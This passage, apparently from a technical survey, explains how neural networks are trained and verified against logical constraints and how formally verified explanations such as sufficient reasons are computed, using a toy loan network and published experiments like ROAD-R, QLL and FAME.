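Once training includes the corner, it can repair the network. Suppose it can change only the weight of 2 on the second term of the score. The penalty at the corner is 0.5 less than 0.3 times this weight, so training lowers the weight, and at 1.6 the highest score in the range is 0.48. The constraint now holds for every applicant it covers. However, the applicant with income 0.6 and debt 0.7, who used to get the loan, now also scores 0.48 and is declined. This applicant and the one at the corner produce the same hidden-layer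 values, 0 and 0.3, so no change to the output node can approve one and decline the other. If applicants like the one now declined usually repay in the data, the prediction loss will push the weight back up, and λ will determine where it settles.

*Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines semantic loss as the negative logarithm of the probability that the network's predictions satisfy the constraint, treating its outputs as independent. With "shark" at 0.9 and "fish" at 0.6, the shark rule has a probability of 0.64, which gives a loss of 0.45. Logic Tensor Networks and other fuzzy methods typically penalise 1 minus the satisfaction degree, which is 0.36 here with the strong product version of "if".

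Training can reduce either of these penalties by raising "fish" or lowering "shark". When "shark" is 0.9 and "fish" is 0.6, the pull on "fish" is 2.25 times as strong as the pull on "shark". When "shark" is 0.1 and "fish" is 0.04, the pull on "shark" is almost ten times as strong as that on "fish". Lowering "shark" is right for a picture of a table, but for a picture of a shark in murky water it teaches the network to stop recognising sharks. Vacuous satisfaction can develop this way during training.

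Semantic loss also takes a lot of computation, because it has to account for every combination of outputs that satisfies the constraint. Li and colleagues could use it in only one of their four tasks.

### Output layers that make violations impossible

A semantic probabilistic layer gives forbidden combinations zero probability, so under the shark rule no image can produce "shark" without "fish". Suppose the network outputs 0.9 for "shark" and 0.6 for "fish". These give probabilities of 0.54 for "shark and fish", 0.36 for "shark but not fish", 0.06 for "fish but not shark" and 0.04 for neither. The layer sets the forbidden 0.36 to zero and divides the others by their sum, 0.64, so they become about 84%, 9% and 6%.

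For the loan constraint, the bank could add a last step that declines everyone in the constraint's range, whatever the network's score. If incomes and debts are evenly spread, this changes the decision for only 0.125% of applicants, and the applicant with income 0.6 and debt 0.7 would still get the loan. A verifier would prove the constraint instantly. But the proof would depend only on the last step, so it would hold even if the network were random.

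A mistaken formula matters more in these layers than in a penalty, because the layers enforce whatever formula they contain. Bortolotti and colleagues point out that a valid output excluded by mistake becomes impossible to predict, while under semantic loss the same mistake only biases training. They tested this by having language models write the constraints for 18 tasks. In one puzzle task, a generated formula allowed only 2% of the valid combinations, and the F1 score was 0.70, compared with 0.81 for the expert's formula. Part of that drop was probably chance, because two other language models wrote formulas equivalent to the expert's that scored 0.76 and 0.77. Ordinary test scores are evidently a weak check on whether an enforced constraint is correct.

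Such a layer also has limits on what it can enforce. Dickens and colleagues note that answering general logical queries about probabilities is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic puzzle, so practical systems restrict the formulas or approximate. A layer that works on one prediction at a time cannot compare two applicants. To guarantee the higher-income rule, a developer would have to restrict the weights, for instance by forbidding negative weights on income and in every later layer. The loan network already satisfies that restriction, which is why the rule was easy to prove.

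### How often ordinary networks break known rules

*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) tested whether networks learn obvious rules from data alone. It used 22 driving videos of about eight minutes each, in which every road user and traffic light has a box with some of 41 labels, such as "pedestrian", "crossing" or "red traffic light". The researchers wrote 243 constraints on the labels. Most forbid two labels on the same box, such as red and green on a traffic light. Others include a rule that anything crossing the road must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. Together, the constraints allow about 5 million of the 2.2 trillion possible label combinations.

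The researchers kept only constraints that all the labels in the dataset satisfied. This meant dropping some sensible rules because of errors in the labels. For example, *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) mentions vehicles labelled as both incoming and outgoing. A network that predicts both for one vehicle may have learned its data well.

Six video networks made predictions without using the constraints. A network assigns a label when its output for that label exceeds a cut-off. At every cut-off from 0.1 to 0.9, more than 90% of the predictions broke at least one constraint. Networks that were better at detection did not necessarily have fewer violations.

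That 90% probably overstates how often the networks' predictions were contradictory. A prediction with no labels breaks exactly two constraints, because every box needs an agent and nearly every agent needs a location. Most predictions also broke roughly two constraints, and the violation rate was highest, at 99%, with the strictest cut-off, when the networks produced the fewest labels. Many of the violations were therefore probably missing labels. However, all six networks sometimes labelled a light as both red and green, which is a more serious error in a car.

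Giunchiglia and colleagues tested penalties based on three fuzzy logics, with three weights each, and none significantly reduced the number of predictions that broke a constraint. A solver fixed these predictions by replacing each forbidden combination of labels with an allowed one, which took a few milliseconds at most. All six networks became slightly worse at detection when the solver changed as few labels as possible, but none became worse when it was set to favor changing labels that the network predicts unreliably.

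The best system combined the penalty with the solver. It scored 31.81 out of 100 on detection, compared with 30.78 for the same network without constraints, and it never broke a rule. Almost all of the improvement in detection came from the penalty, since the network scored 31.78 with the penalty alone. The solver was responsible for all of the compliance.

### How much penalties help, and what they cost

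Penalties have worked much better in experiments that included a search for counterexamples during training. In *Towards Correct-by-Construction Machine-Learnt Models*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan report results for a classifier of German traffic signs. The constraint required the total probability of each group of related signs, such as all speed limits, to be very low or very high, even after large changes to the image.

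| Training | Correct predictions | Constraint satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.7% | 22.2% |
| DL2 | 31.9% | 84.1% |
| Gödel | 34.8% | 99.4% |
| Łukasiewicz | 34.1% | 74.5% |
| Product | 28.0% | 79.8% |
| Yager (another fuzzy logic) | 33.4% | 90.1% |

Training with every logic raised constraint satisfaction a lot, but the classifier lost more than a third of its correct predictions. The constraint may be partly responsible because it requires high confidence in some group, whether or not it is the right one. A network that assigned every image to speed limits would satisfy it perfectly.

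How much accuracy is lost by imposing a constraint during training depends on the constraint. When the same group required only that the output change little when the image changed, constraint satisfaction on the traffic signs rose from 28.45% to 56.46% with DL2 and 68.76% with fuzzy logic, with no noticeable loss of accuracy. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* found that accuracy and satisfaction rose and fell irregularly as the weight λ changed, which makes a good value hard to predict. The later experiments adjusted λ automatically.

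How researchers measure satisfaction can matter even more than how they train. In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers of handwritten digits to keep their outputs nearly unchanged when the image changes. They tested each classifier with one random change per image and then with PGD, which looks for the worst change:

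| Training | Correct predictions | Satisfied after random changes | Satisfied after PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.3% | 85.6% | 0.5% |
| DL2 | 97.0% | 98.1% | 92.4% |
| Fuzzy logic | 86.3% | 99.2% | 92.2% |

The ordinary classifier looks fairly robust in the third column but not at all robust in the last. Most images can be changed in a way that breaks the constraint, but a single random change usually doesn't break it.

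The same researchers trained a small controller for a gliding drone. One rule required the drone to pitch up when it is just above its intended path, moving fast and pitching down quickly. The ordinary controller broke this rule in every test. The controller trained with DL2 satisfied it in all random tests and in 95.31% of the PGD tests, but its typical error was about 10% of the output range, up from about 3%. The drone's satisfaction figures are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests only 64 test points. By the formula for clean samples, 64 random draws without a violation are still compatible with a violation rate of up to 4.6%.

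The way training rounds were selected also slightly inflates these figures. The digit results come from whichever of the last ten rounds had the highest product of accuracy and the two satisfaction rates on the test set. The 2024 comparison used a similar method. This selection can't explain a rise from 0.5% to 92%, but it could account for small differences between logics.

### Whether constraint training makes proofs easier

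*Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026) provides the best evidence. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues trained small image classifiers with various logics, attacked them with PGD, and then used the verifier Marabou to check the same constraints, with a limit of 30 seconds per image. Their own logic, QLL, has no cut-off at zero, so the penalty keeps falling after the network satisfies the constraint. It also uses smooth versions of the minimum and maximum, so every part of a formula influences training throughout.

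One constraint concerned pictures of clothes and shoes. If the picture shows an item of clothing, the score for the correct class must be at least as high as the score for every kind of footwear, and the reverse for footwear, even after small changes to the pixels. The other required a digit classifier to keep the correct label after somewhat larger changes. These are averages over five training runs, in percent:

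| Constraint | Training | Correct predictions | No violation found by PGD | Proved | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing and footwear | Ordinary | 87.4 | 35.8 | 19.0 | 1.8 |
| | DL2 | 86.9 | 99.8 | 31.0 | 36.6 |
| | QLL | 85.2 | 99.0 | 87.2 | 12.0 |
| Digits keep their label | Ordinary | 97.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | DL2 | 97.1 | 70.4 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
| | Gödel | 97.5 | 94.7 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
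| | QLL | 96.1 | 67.7 | 46.0 | 30.0 |

Training a network with a constraint can make the constraint provable for many more images, but it doesn't necessarily make verification easier. For clothing and footwear, Marabou resolved 98% of the queries about ordinary networks, mostly by finding counterexamples, but only 63% of those about networks trained with DL2. Training had probably removed the obvious violations, leaving cases that took longer than 30 seconds to decide.

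The Gödel result for digits shows that a test can miss violations that formal verification finds. PGD found no violation for 94.7% of the images, yet Marabou found a counterexample for nearly all of them. PGD follows gradients, and with Gödel logic these disappear wherever the network satisfies the constraint. The researchers appear to have attacked each constraint-trained network with the same logic used to train it. If so, the attack had no gradient to follow in the same regions where training had none.

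The ordinary networks' 19.0% is also suspicious because it was identical in all five runs. Perhaps the constraint holds automatically for some pictures, such as bags, which are neither clothing nor footwear. If such pictures make up the whole 19%, QLL made the constraint provable for about 84% of the remaining pictures and DL2 for only about 15%.

A simpler constraint, which requires the output for the correct digit to stay above a fixed threshold, helps to show why QLL did better. It contains no "and" or "or", so the logics differ mainly in whether the penalty stops at zero. Marabou proved it for 24.2% of images with DL2 and 93.4% with QLL. QLL's penalty continues below zero and so rewards a safety margin, which may leave room for the verifier's loose bounds. Flinkow and colleagues say they can't yet explain QLL's results adequately, and they have no formula that turns a low penalty into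 a guarantee. The results also vary widely. The 46.0% for digits has a standard deviation of 23.2 points across the five runs, and even QLL reached only 14.7% for a constraint about which faces of a die can be visible together.

### Alternating between checking and retraining

These experiments use one formula for both training and verification. In continuous verification, a developer checks the constraint, retrains the network if the check fails, and checks again. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez did the same in their quagga example, using fuzzy scores instead of proofs.

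In the simplest version, the verifier supplies the training examples. For the loan network, it would return the applicant with income 0.3 and debt 1.0. The developer would add a penalty for approving this applicant, and training might lower the weight on the second term to 1.6. The next check would prove the constraint. But a larger network could learn to decline this one applicant and still approve someone with an income of 0.29 and the same debt, so the loop might need many rounds.

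Repeatedly checking and adjusting the network might also never finish. If the bank also insisted on approving the applicant with income 0.6 and debt 0.7, no adjustment to the output node could satisfy both demands. The developer would have to let training change the hidden layer or give up one of the demands. Each round also has to repeat all the checks, including those for constraints the network already satisfied.

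Certified training reduces an upper bound on the worst penalty, without searching for individual counterexamples. PGD finds a bad input but perhaps not the worst one, so training against it reduces only a lower bound, as Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan explain. For the loan constraint, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 0.3 times the weight on the second term, and once training brings this below 0.5, the constraint is proved for the whole range. The bounds can be loose in larger networks, so certified training may reduce accuracy to remove violations that don't exist.

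### Whether trained-in satisfaction is still evidence

A proof that a network satisfies a constraint is informative even if the network was trained to satisfy it, because the proof depends only on the final weights. The revised loan network, with its weight of 1.6, satisfies the constraint just as certainly as a network that reached the same weight by ordinary training.

For data checks, the limit of roughly 3/n on the violation rate is valid only if the n inputs played no part in choosing the network. If a developer trains a network until it satisfies the constraint for 100 applicants, checking the same 100 is certain to find no violations and puts no limit on the violation rate for other applicants. Checking 100 new applicants makes the limit valid again, however hard the developer trained the network to satisfy the constraint. But if the developer tries several values of λ and keeps the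 network that does best on the new applicants, those applicants have become part of the training and the limit no longer applies.

A satisfied constraint is stronger evidence about the training data when it was not imposed during training. Suppose someone wants to know whether a network learned from past loans that higher incomes are safer. If an unrestricted network satisfies this rule, that is some evidence that it did. If the developer forced the weights on income to be positive, the rule would hold even for a network trained on random decisions, so satisfying it is no evidence about the loans. If training only penalized violations, the evidence falls in between, depending on how strong the penalty was.

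Even so, the effect of constraint training on accuracy can reveal something about the data. In the experiment with a fixed threshold for digits, ordinary networks classified 97.6% of images correctly, and Marabou proved the constraint for 2.0% of them. With QLL, the figures were 97.5% and 93.4%. Networks with and without the property fit the data about equally well, so the data hardly favoured either. When a penalty instead causes a large loss of accuracy, as with the groups of traffic signs, the constraint may conflict with the data, the network may be too small to satisfy both, or the training method may be poor.

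Developers who impose constraints can still collect independent evidence about what a network learned. If they use an output layer to enforce the constraints, they can record how often it changes a prediction. On ROAD-R, the final system violated no constraints, but more than 90% of the underlying networks' predictions needed correcting. If developers use a penalty instead, they can leave some constraints out of training and check them afterwards. ROAD-R would suit this well because Giunchiglia and colleagues removed every constraint that followed logically from the others, so obeying the rest would not guarantee that a network satisfied the omitted ones.

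## Explanations that are verified constraints

In every check so far, a person wrote the constraint first. For a single decision, an algorithm can instead find the constraint by working out which of the input's feature values guarantee that decision. This is the closest formal link between verification and explanation, because the explanation is a constraint that the algorithm proves while finding it.

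### Sufficient reasons

Suppose the bank declines an applicant with income 0.1 and debt 0.9, who scores 0, and the applicant asks why. If the income stays at 0.1 and the debt varies from 0 to 1, the first term of the score is at most 0.1, when the debt is 0, and the second is at most 0.2, when the debt is 1. The two terms can't reach these maximums together, and the score never exceeds 0.2, so the bank declines whatever the debt. The income alone therefore guarantees the decision. The debt alone does not, because an applicant with debt 0.9 and income 1 scores 0.1 + 2·0.9 = 1.9, and the bank approves.

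Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, would call the income of 0.1 a sufficient reason. In general, if a model f makes decision c on an input v, a set S of features is sufficient when

*for all x: if x agrees with v on every feature in S, then f(x) = c*

S is a sufficient reason if, in addition, removing any feature from it makes this statement false. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, calls this an "abductive explanation". It is a "for all" constraint that a verifier can prove like any other, except that it must not contain unnecessary features.

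The loan network shows why that extra requirement matters. It satisfies the earlier constraint that the bank declines everyone with an income below 0.25 and a debt of at least 0.8, but the condition on debt is unnecessary. An applicant's score is at most twice their income, which it reaches when their debt is 1, so the network declines everyone with an income below 0.25, whatever their debt. Someone who read only the longer constraint might think that these applicants' debts had counted against them.

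A sufficient reason also can't hold vacuously, because the applicant it explains always meets its condition. If a model approves everyone, the sufficient reason for each approval is the empty set, because nothing about the applicant made a difference. Such a model would satisfy the higher-income rule, just as a sensible one would.

Even decision trees, which many people consider easy to read, can benefit from this analysis. Marques-Silva examines a tree that classifies tic-tac-toe boards. The path to one decision tests five squares, but the values of two of them, the bottom-right and top-right, guarantee the decision. The obvious explanation, which lists all five, therefore includes three unnecessary tests. In other trees, the number of unnecessary tests on a path can be arbitrarily large.

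A very short reason can be worrying. Darwiche describes a network that tells a handwritten 0 from a 1 with 98.74% accuracy. For one image of a 0, three of the 256 pixels are a sufficient reason. As long as those three stay white, the network outputs 0 whatever the other 253 are. This describes the network precisely, but it is a poor definition of a 0 because the network would also label a drawing of a 1 as a 0 if those three pixels were white.

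### Finding one by deletion

A simple algorithm can find a sufficient reason using any complete verifier. It starts with every feature fixed at the applicant's value, which guarantees the decision. It then frees one feature at a time and uses the verifier to check whether the decision can now change. If the verifier proves that it can't, the feature stays free. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the algorithm fixes the feature again.

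For the applicant with income 0.1 and debt 0.9, the algorithm can let the debt vary. When it lets the income vary too, the verifier finds a counterexample, such as an income of 1, so the income has to stay fixed. One pass through the features is enough because letting more features vary can only add counterexamples, so a feature that had to stay fixed early on will still have to stay fixed at the end.

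The algorithm needs one verifier call per feature, and each call solves a problem that is NP-hard for a neural network. A 28 × 28 pixel image takes 784 calls. At 100 seconds each, a typical time limit in the 2026 verification competition, explaining one decision could take almost 22 hours.

For images, researchers usually make the question easier by letting each free feature change only by a small amount ε. If the decision is robust to changes of that size, its sufficient reason is empty. For example, the approval of the applicant with income 0.8 and debt 0.2 stands even if both figures change by up to 0.05, so its sufficient reason is empty for ε = 0.05. This kind of explanation mainly explains why a decision is or isn't stable, so an empty reason doesn't mean that the network didn't use the image.

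If the changes can be as large as 0.06, the result depends on the order in which the algorithm tries the features. If it tries the income first, it can free that feature, because the score stays at 0.54 or above. It then can't free the debt, because an applicant with income 0.74 and debt 0.26 scores 0.48, so the debt is the sufficient reason. If it tries the debt first, the income is the sufficient reason instead. Both reasons are correct, and neither can be shortened.

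The same example shows why an algorithm can't check features separately and free every one that passes. Each of the two features would pass on its own, but freeing both allows the decision to change. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) identify this as the main obstacle to running the checks in parallel.

### What would change the decision

The declined applicant may be more interested in what would have got them the loan. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that could change the decision if they took other values while the rest stayed the same. For the applicant with income 0.1 and debt 0.9, the contrastive explanation is income, because the bank would approve someone with an income of 1 and the same debt but would decline anyone with an income of 0.1, whatever their debt.

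The two kinds of explanation determine each other. Every sufficient reason is a minimal set that shares at least one feature with each contrastive explanation, and the reverse is also true. This relation is known as hitting-set duality. One half of the argument is easy to see. If a sufficient reason shared no feature with some contrastive explanation, we could keep the sufficient reason fixed and change the decision anyway, which is a contradiction. Three applicants to the bank illustrate the duality:

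| Applicant | Decision | Allowed changes | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 0.1, debt 0.9 | declined | any | {income} | {income} |
| Income 0.6, debt 0.7 | approved | any | {income, debt} | {income} and {debt} |
| Income 0.8, debt 0.2 | approved | up to 0.06 each | {income} and {debt} | {income, debt} |

In the second row, a set must contain both features to share a feature with each contrastive explanation. In the third row, either feature is enough, because the decision changes only if both figures change.

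The second applicant's sufficient reason looks unremarkable, since one would expect a bank to consider both income and debt. The contrastive explanation that consists of debt alone is more revealing, because it shows that with an income of 0.6, this applicant would lose the loan only if their debt were lower. A loan officer who saw such a counterexample would discover that the network breaks the lower-debt rule, even if nobody had thought to write that rule down.

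### Robin, Scott and a biased classifier

Sufficient reasons can also settle whether a model satisfies a fairness constraint. Darwiche and Hirth demonstrate this with a college admissions classifier that has five yes-or-no features. It admits an applicant if

*(exam and first-time and (grades or work)) or (exam and not first-time and rich) or (grades and work and rich)*

Here "exam" means that the applicant passed the entrance exam, "first-time" that they have not applied before, "grades" that their grades are good, "work" that they have work experience, and "rich" that they come from a rich hometown. The last feature is protected, so it should not affect the decision. Robin has all five characteristics. Scott has all of them except that he has applied before. The classifier admits both, for these sufficient reasons:

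| Robin | Scott |
|---|---|
| exam, first-time, grades | exam, not first-time, rich |
| exam, first-time, work | exam, grades, rich |
| exam, grades, rich | exam, work, rich |
| exam, work, rich | grades, work, rich |
| grades, work, rich | |

Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features would reverse it. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient reason for it contains a protected feature. Every sufficient reason for Scott's admission includes his rich hometown, a protected feature, so the decision is biased, and the classifier would have rejected him without the rich hometown. The first two sufficient reasons for Robin's admission don't include the hometown, so Robin would be admitted with or without it.

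The list of reasons for Robin's admission nevertheless proves that the classifier is biased. One of the reasons is "exam, grades, rich". Because nothing in it is unnecessary, passing the exam and having good grades cannot be enough for admission. The classifier must therefore reject at least one possible applicant who has both but doesn't come from a rich hometown, and it would admit the same person if they did. These two applicants are a counterexample to the individual fairness constraint, which requires the same decision for any two people who differ only in a sensitive feature.

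Even if no reason for a particular decision contains a protected feature, the classifier may still make biased decisions about other people.

A decision can have exponentially many sufficient reasons, so listing them is often impractical. Darwiche and Hirth instead compute the "complete reason", a single formula that is true when at least one of the sufficient reasons holds. Once the classifier has been compiled into a suitable circuit, this takes time proportional to the circuit's size. The formula is enough to determine whether the decision is biased. It also supports statements about what would happen if an applicant's characteristics were different. For example, April, who has Robin's characteristics except for the rich hometown, would get in even without work experience because she passed the exam, has good grades and is a first-time applicant.

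### Explanations that cover more inputs

The statement that the bank declines everyone with an income of exactly 0.1 covers very few people. Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, avoid this limitation by accepting any formula φ that guarantees the class:

*for all x: if φ(x), then f(x) = c*

They compare several explanations for a small network with three inputs between 0 and 4. The network assigns the input (1, 1, 3) to its first class. Each of the following conditions guarantees that class, but they cover very different shares of the possible inputs:

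| Condition | Shape | Share of inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3 | line | 0% |
| x₁ ≥ 1 and x₃ ≥ 3 | box | 18.75% |
| x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4 | prism | 50% |

The last condition is as short as the others but covers far more because a high value of one input can make up for a low value of the other.

For the loan network, we can widen the income of 0.1 to any income below 0.25 and still guarantee rejection. Any income of at least 0.75 guarantees approval. For incomes in between, the decision always depends on both features. These three facts give a reasonable picture of the whole network, and a reader can remember them.

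An explanation that covers more inputs isn't always better. The widest possible explanation for a declined application is "the score is below 0.5". It covers every declined applicant and is certainly true, but it only restates the model. Kolárik and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation must be meaningful to people as well as general, and these aims conflict when the boundary between the classes is complicated.

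### Putting questions to a model

Users may have questions that no standard type of explanation answers. FOIL, a query language that Arenas, Baez and colleagues introduced in *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (2021), lets them write their own in first-order logic. Its variables stand for inputs in which some features may be blank. The formula Pos(x) means that x is complete and the model classifies it as positive, and x ⊆ y means that y agrees with x wherever x is filled in. A user can then say that a partial input y guarantees the positive decision on x:

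*Pos(x) and y ⊆ x, and for all complete z: if y ⊆ z, then Pos(z)*

With such a language, nobody has to design a new algorithm for every new question. But some FOIL queries are hard to answer even when the model is a decision tree, so Arenas and colleagues restrict the queries or the models to get fast answers.

How hard a question is depends largely on the type of model. Marques-Silva collects results on several common questions:

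| Question | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model ever output this class? | linear time | NP-complete |
| What is one sufficient reason? | polynomial time | one NP-hard check per feature |
| What are all the contrastive explanations? | polynomial time | there may be exponentially many |
| Does this feature appear in any explanation? | polynomial time | probably harder than any NP problem |

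Trees are easy because every input follows exactly one path. The decision stays the same as long as the input fails at least one test on every path that leads to a different decision. In the tic-tac-toe tree, three paths lead to the other class. The board fails the first at the bottom-right square, the second at the top-right square, and the third at both the top-left and top-right squares. Changing the top-right square alone puts the board on the second path, so the third path adds no new explanation. The contrastive explanations are the bottom-right square and the top-right square, and by duality these two squares together form the only sufficient reason.

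Random forests are hard to explain in theory, but according to Marques-Silva, solvers can find explanations for forests with thousands of nodes, a typical size in practice. He wrote in 2022 that exact methods could handle neural networks of only a few tens of neurons.

Explanations also take little computation to find for any model that is monotone in all its features and fast to run. The algorithm can run the model on the lowest and highest values of a free feature instead of searching through all of them. The three-tree forest discussed earlier satisfies both the higher-income and lower-debt rules, so the bank can find out whether an approved applicant's debt matters by trying only the largest possible debt. Proving a constraint once can therefore make every later explanation much easier to find. The loan network breaks the lower-debt rule, and this shortcut would give the wrong answer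 for an applicant with income 0.6, because the bank approves the applicant at debts of 0 and 1 but not at many debts in between.

Some queries expose errors in the model. Marques-Silva describes a published decision tree for diagnosing a form of meningitis from nine features, including vomiting, a stiff neck and where the patient lives. Asking whether any explanation for a positive diagnosis contains no symptoms revealed that the tree gives this diagnosis to every patient over five who lives in a rural area.

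### Checking heuristic explanations

The most widely used explanation tools don't prove that their explanations are correct. LIME and SHAP estimate how much each feature contributed to a decision, and Anchor uses sampling to look for a few features that nearly always lead to the same decision. Marques-Silva considers such tools unsafe for important decisions because their explanations are often logically wrong. He mentions an explanation of a declined loan that was also consistent with an approved one.

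This can happen with the loan network, which declines an applicant with income 0.28 and debt 0.9, who scores 0.36. At that income, it declines anyone with a debt below 0.97. If debts are evenly spread, a tool that accepts any explanation that holds for 95% of samples will probably report that income alone explains the decision. A verifier finds exceptions such as a debt of 1.0, which gives a score of 0.56. The true sufficient reason includes both income and debt.

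Darwiche describes a classification that researchers have used to check Anchor against exact explanations. An explanation is optimistic if it leaves out part of a sufficient reason, like the one above. It is pessimistic if it contains a sufficient reason plus something unnecessary, such as the debt of the applicant with income 0.1. Pessimistic explanations guarantee the decision, so the deletion algorithm can start from one and remove what isn't needed. For an optimistic explanation, the algorithm first has to add features until the guarantee holds.

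Formal explanations are often too long for people to take in, and Marques-Silva suggests shortening them by allowing a small, stated probability that the decision changes. In the tic-tac-toe tree, fixing the top-right square alone keeps the decision the same for 14 of the 16 ways to fill in the other features, or 87.5%. For the bank's applicant, "your income, in 97% of cases" would be a reasonable answer. This percentage is exact, unlike Anchor's estimate from samples, but it depends on how common each debt is assumed to be. Such probabilities are easy to compute for trees, but for Boolean circuits in general, finding a short explanation that reaches a given probability is harder than an NP-complete problem.

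Nor are formal methods always slower. Marques-Silva reports that solvers have found exact explanations for random forests faster than heuristic tools found approximate ones.

### Inputs that cannot occur

A sufficient reason has to hold for every combination of the free features, including combinations that never occur. This can make explanations longer than necessary. Marques-Silva gives the example of an animal classifier with one feature for the animal's order and another for whether it has wings. If the order is the one that includes elephants, the definition still counts winged elephants as possible, so an explanation may have to include "no wings" to rule them out.

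The remedy is to add a domain constraint, which says which inputs are possible:

*for all x: if x is possible and agrees with v on every feature in S, then f(x) = c*

Suppose, as before, that the bank turns away everyone with a debt above 0.9 before the model scores them. For the applicant with income 0.28 and debt 0.9, the highest possible score at that income is now 0.36, so the income alone becomes a sufficient reason. The heuristic explanation that was wrong over the full range of debts is correct over this smaller range. The debt is also no longer a contrastive explanation, because no debt that the bank accepts would change the decision.

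The duality still holds under a domain constraint. For decision trees, if the constraint consists of simple if-then rules, finding an explanation still takes only polynomial time. The hard part is knowing which inputs are possible. Marques-Silva reports experiments in which rules about the features, learned from the training data, led to shorter sufficient reasons and longer contrastive explanations. Contrastive explanations can grow because some features have to change together. For example, an animal can't change from an elephant to a bat without also gaining wings.

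A learned rule may reflect gaps in the data. If the bank had never received an application with a debt above 0.9, an algorithm might conclude that such debts are impossible. The first person with an income of 0.28 and a debt of 1.0 would then get the loan, contrary to a supposedly proved explanation. The meningitis tree has a similar problem. Its developers could object that doctors would test only patients with symptoms. A domain constraint to that effect would remove symptom-free patients from the analysis, but it wouldn't stop someone from using the tree on them.

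### Larger networks

One way to reduce the computation is to explain a simpler copy of the network. Beyene and Sahu (2022), in *Practical Analysis of Neural Networks Using Constraints Solving*, extract rules from a driving network and propose using the same kind of logical formula to verify its safety and describe its decision boundaries. For each of four driving scenarios, they extracted between 1,382 and 12,414 rules, averaging 14 to 21 conditions each. A solver processed each set in 2 to 43 minutes. Any guarantee is about the rules, so it applies to the network only as far as the rules match it.

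Other researchers work on the network itself and try to make fewer or faster verifier calls. *VeriX* (2022) frees pixels one at a time, and the order strongly affects both the running time and the size of the explanation. The best order would start with the pixels that matter least, but identifying those pixels is the purpose of the explanation. Its successor VeriX+, introduced in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), tests pixels in batches and splits a batch only if the test fails. More general explanations can take longer to compute. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025), which produces formulas like the prism above, reports that its running time rose faster than VeriX's as networks became deeper.

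FAME, the method that Boumazouza and colleagues developed, can free many pixels at once because it adds up their effects. For the approved applicant with income 0.8 and debt 0.2, the score is always at least income minus debt when both figures can change by up to 0.06. That bound is 0.6 for the applicant's actual figures, a margin of 0.1 above the cut-off. Freeing the income can lower the bound by 0.06, and so can freeing the debt, so either fits within the margin on its own, but the total of 0.12 for both is too much. For an image, FAME adds up the effects of the pixels in the same way and frees as many as fit within the margin.

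The bounds for a large network are loose, so FAME may keep some pixels fixed unnecessarily. Boumazouza and colleagues therefore search for a counterexample for each remaining pixel, and can then run VeriX+ to measure how far the explanation is from one that cannot be shortened. They report smaller explanations and shorter running times than VeriX+ on medium-sized and large networks. They also report the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a much deeper type of image classifier, on small colour photographs.

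Verifier timeouts can also make an explanation too large to be useful. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) used the standard method to explain how a network with about 230,000 ReLU nodes classified one handwritten digit, and the explanation covered a large part of the image. Whenever the verifier timed out on a pixel, the method had to keep that pixel fixed, so the explanation mixed pixels that affect the decision with pixels the verifier couldn't settle.

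FaVeX, a method by De Palma and colleagues, separates features that the verifier has proved can vary, features for which it has found a counterexample, and features it couldn't settle. It also leaves unsettled features free while it checks the rest, which gives it more chances to find counterexamples. In one example, a small network classifies breast tumours from nine measurements. The standard method returned the sixth, seventh and ninth measurements, but the verifier had timed out on the seventh and ninth. FaVeX found counterexamples for the sixth, eighth and ninth and left only the seventh unsettled. For the handwritten digit, the pixels with counterexamples covered only a small part of the image, and changing them altered the digit in a way that a person could recognise.

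## Satisfied constraints and misread symbols in hybrid systems

When the input is an image, a sufficient reason is a set of pixels, which a person still has to interpret. A hybrid system can give an explanation that is easier to read because named symbols connect the image to the decision. In the systems considered here, a network turns an image into symbols such as "red light" and "pedestrian", and explicit rules turn those symbols into a decision such as "stop".

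A developer can verify the network, the rules, or both together. Suppose the rules require a car to stop if the network outputs "pedestrian". A proof about the rules alone shows that the car stops whenever this symbol is on, but this proof is trivial and would hold even if the network's outputs were random. A proof about the network alone might show that tiny changes to an image never switch the symbol on or off. A proof about the whole system covers everything from the image to the decision. None of these proofs shows that the symbol is on when a pedestrian is in the road, because nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels.

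### Proofs about the whole system

Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, verify systems that reason with probabilities. In their driving example, two networks receive the same dashcam image. One outputs the probabilities of a red light and of a car in front, and the other divides its probability between braking and accelerating. The constraint is:

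*if there is a red light or a car in front, then brake; and accelerate exactly when not braking*

Braking always satisfies this constraint, and accelerating satisfies it only if there is neither a red light nor a car in front. If those two events are independent, the probability that the constraint holds is therefore

*p = brake + accelerate · (1 − red light) · (1 − car in front)*

With probabilities of 0.7 for braking, 0.3 for accelerating, 0.6 for a red light and 0.8 for a car in front, this gives 0.7 + 0.3·0.4·0.2 = 0.724.

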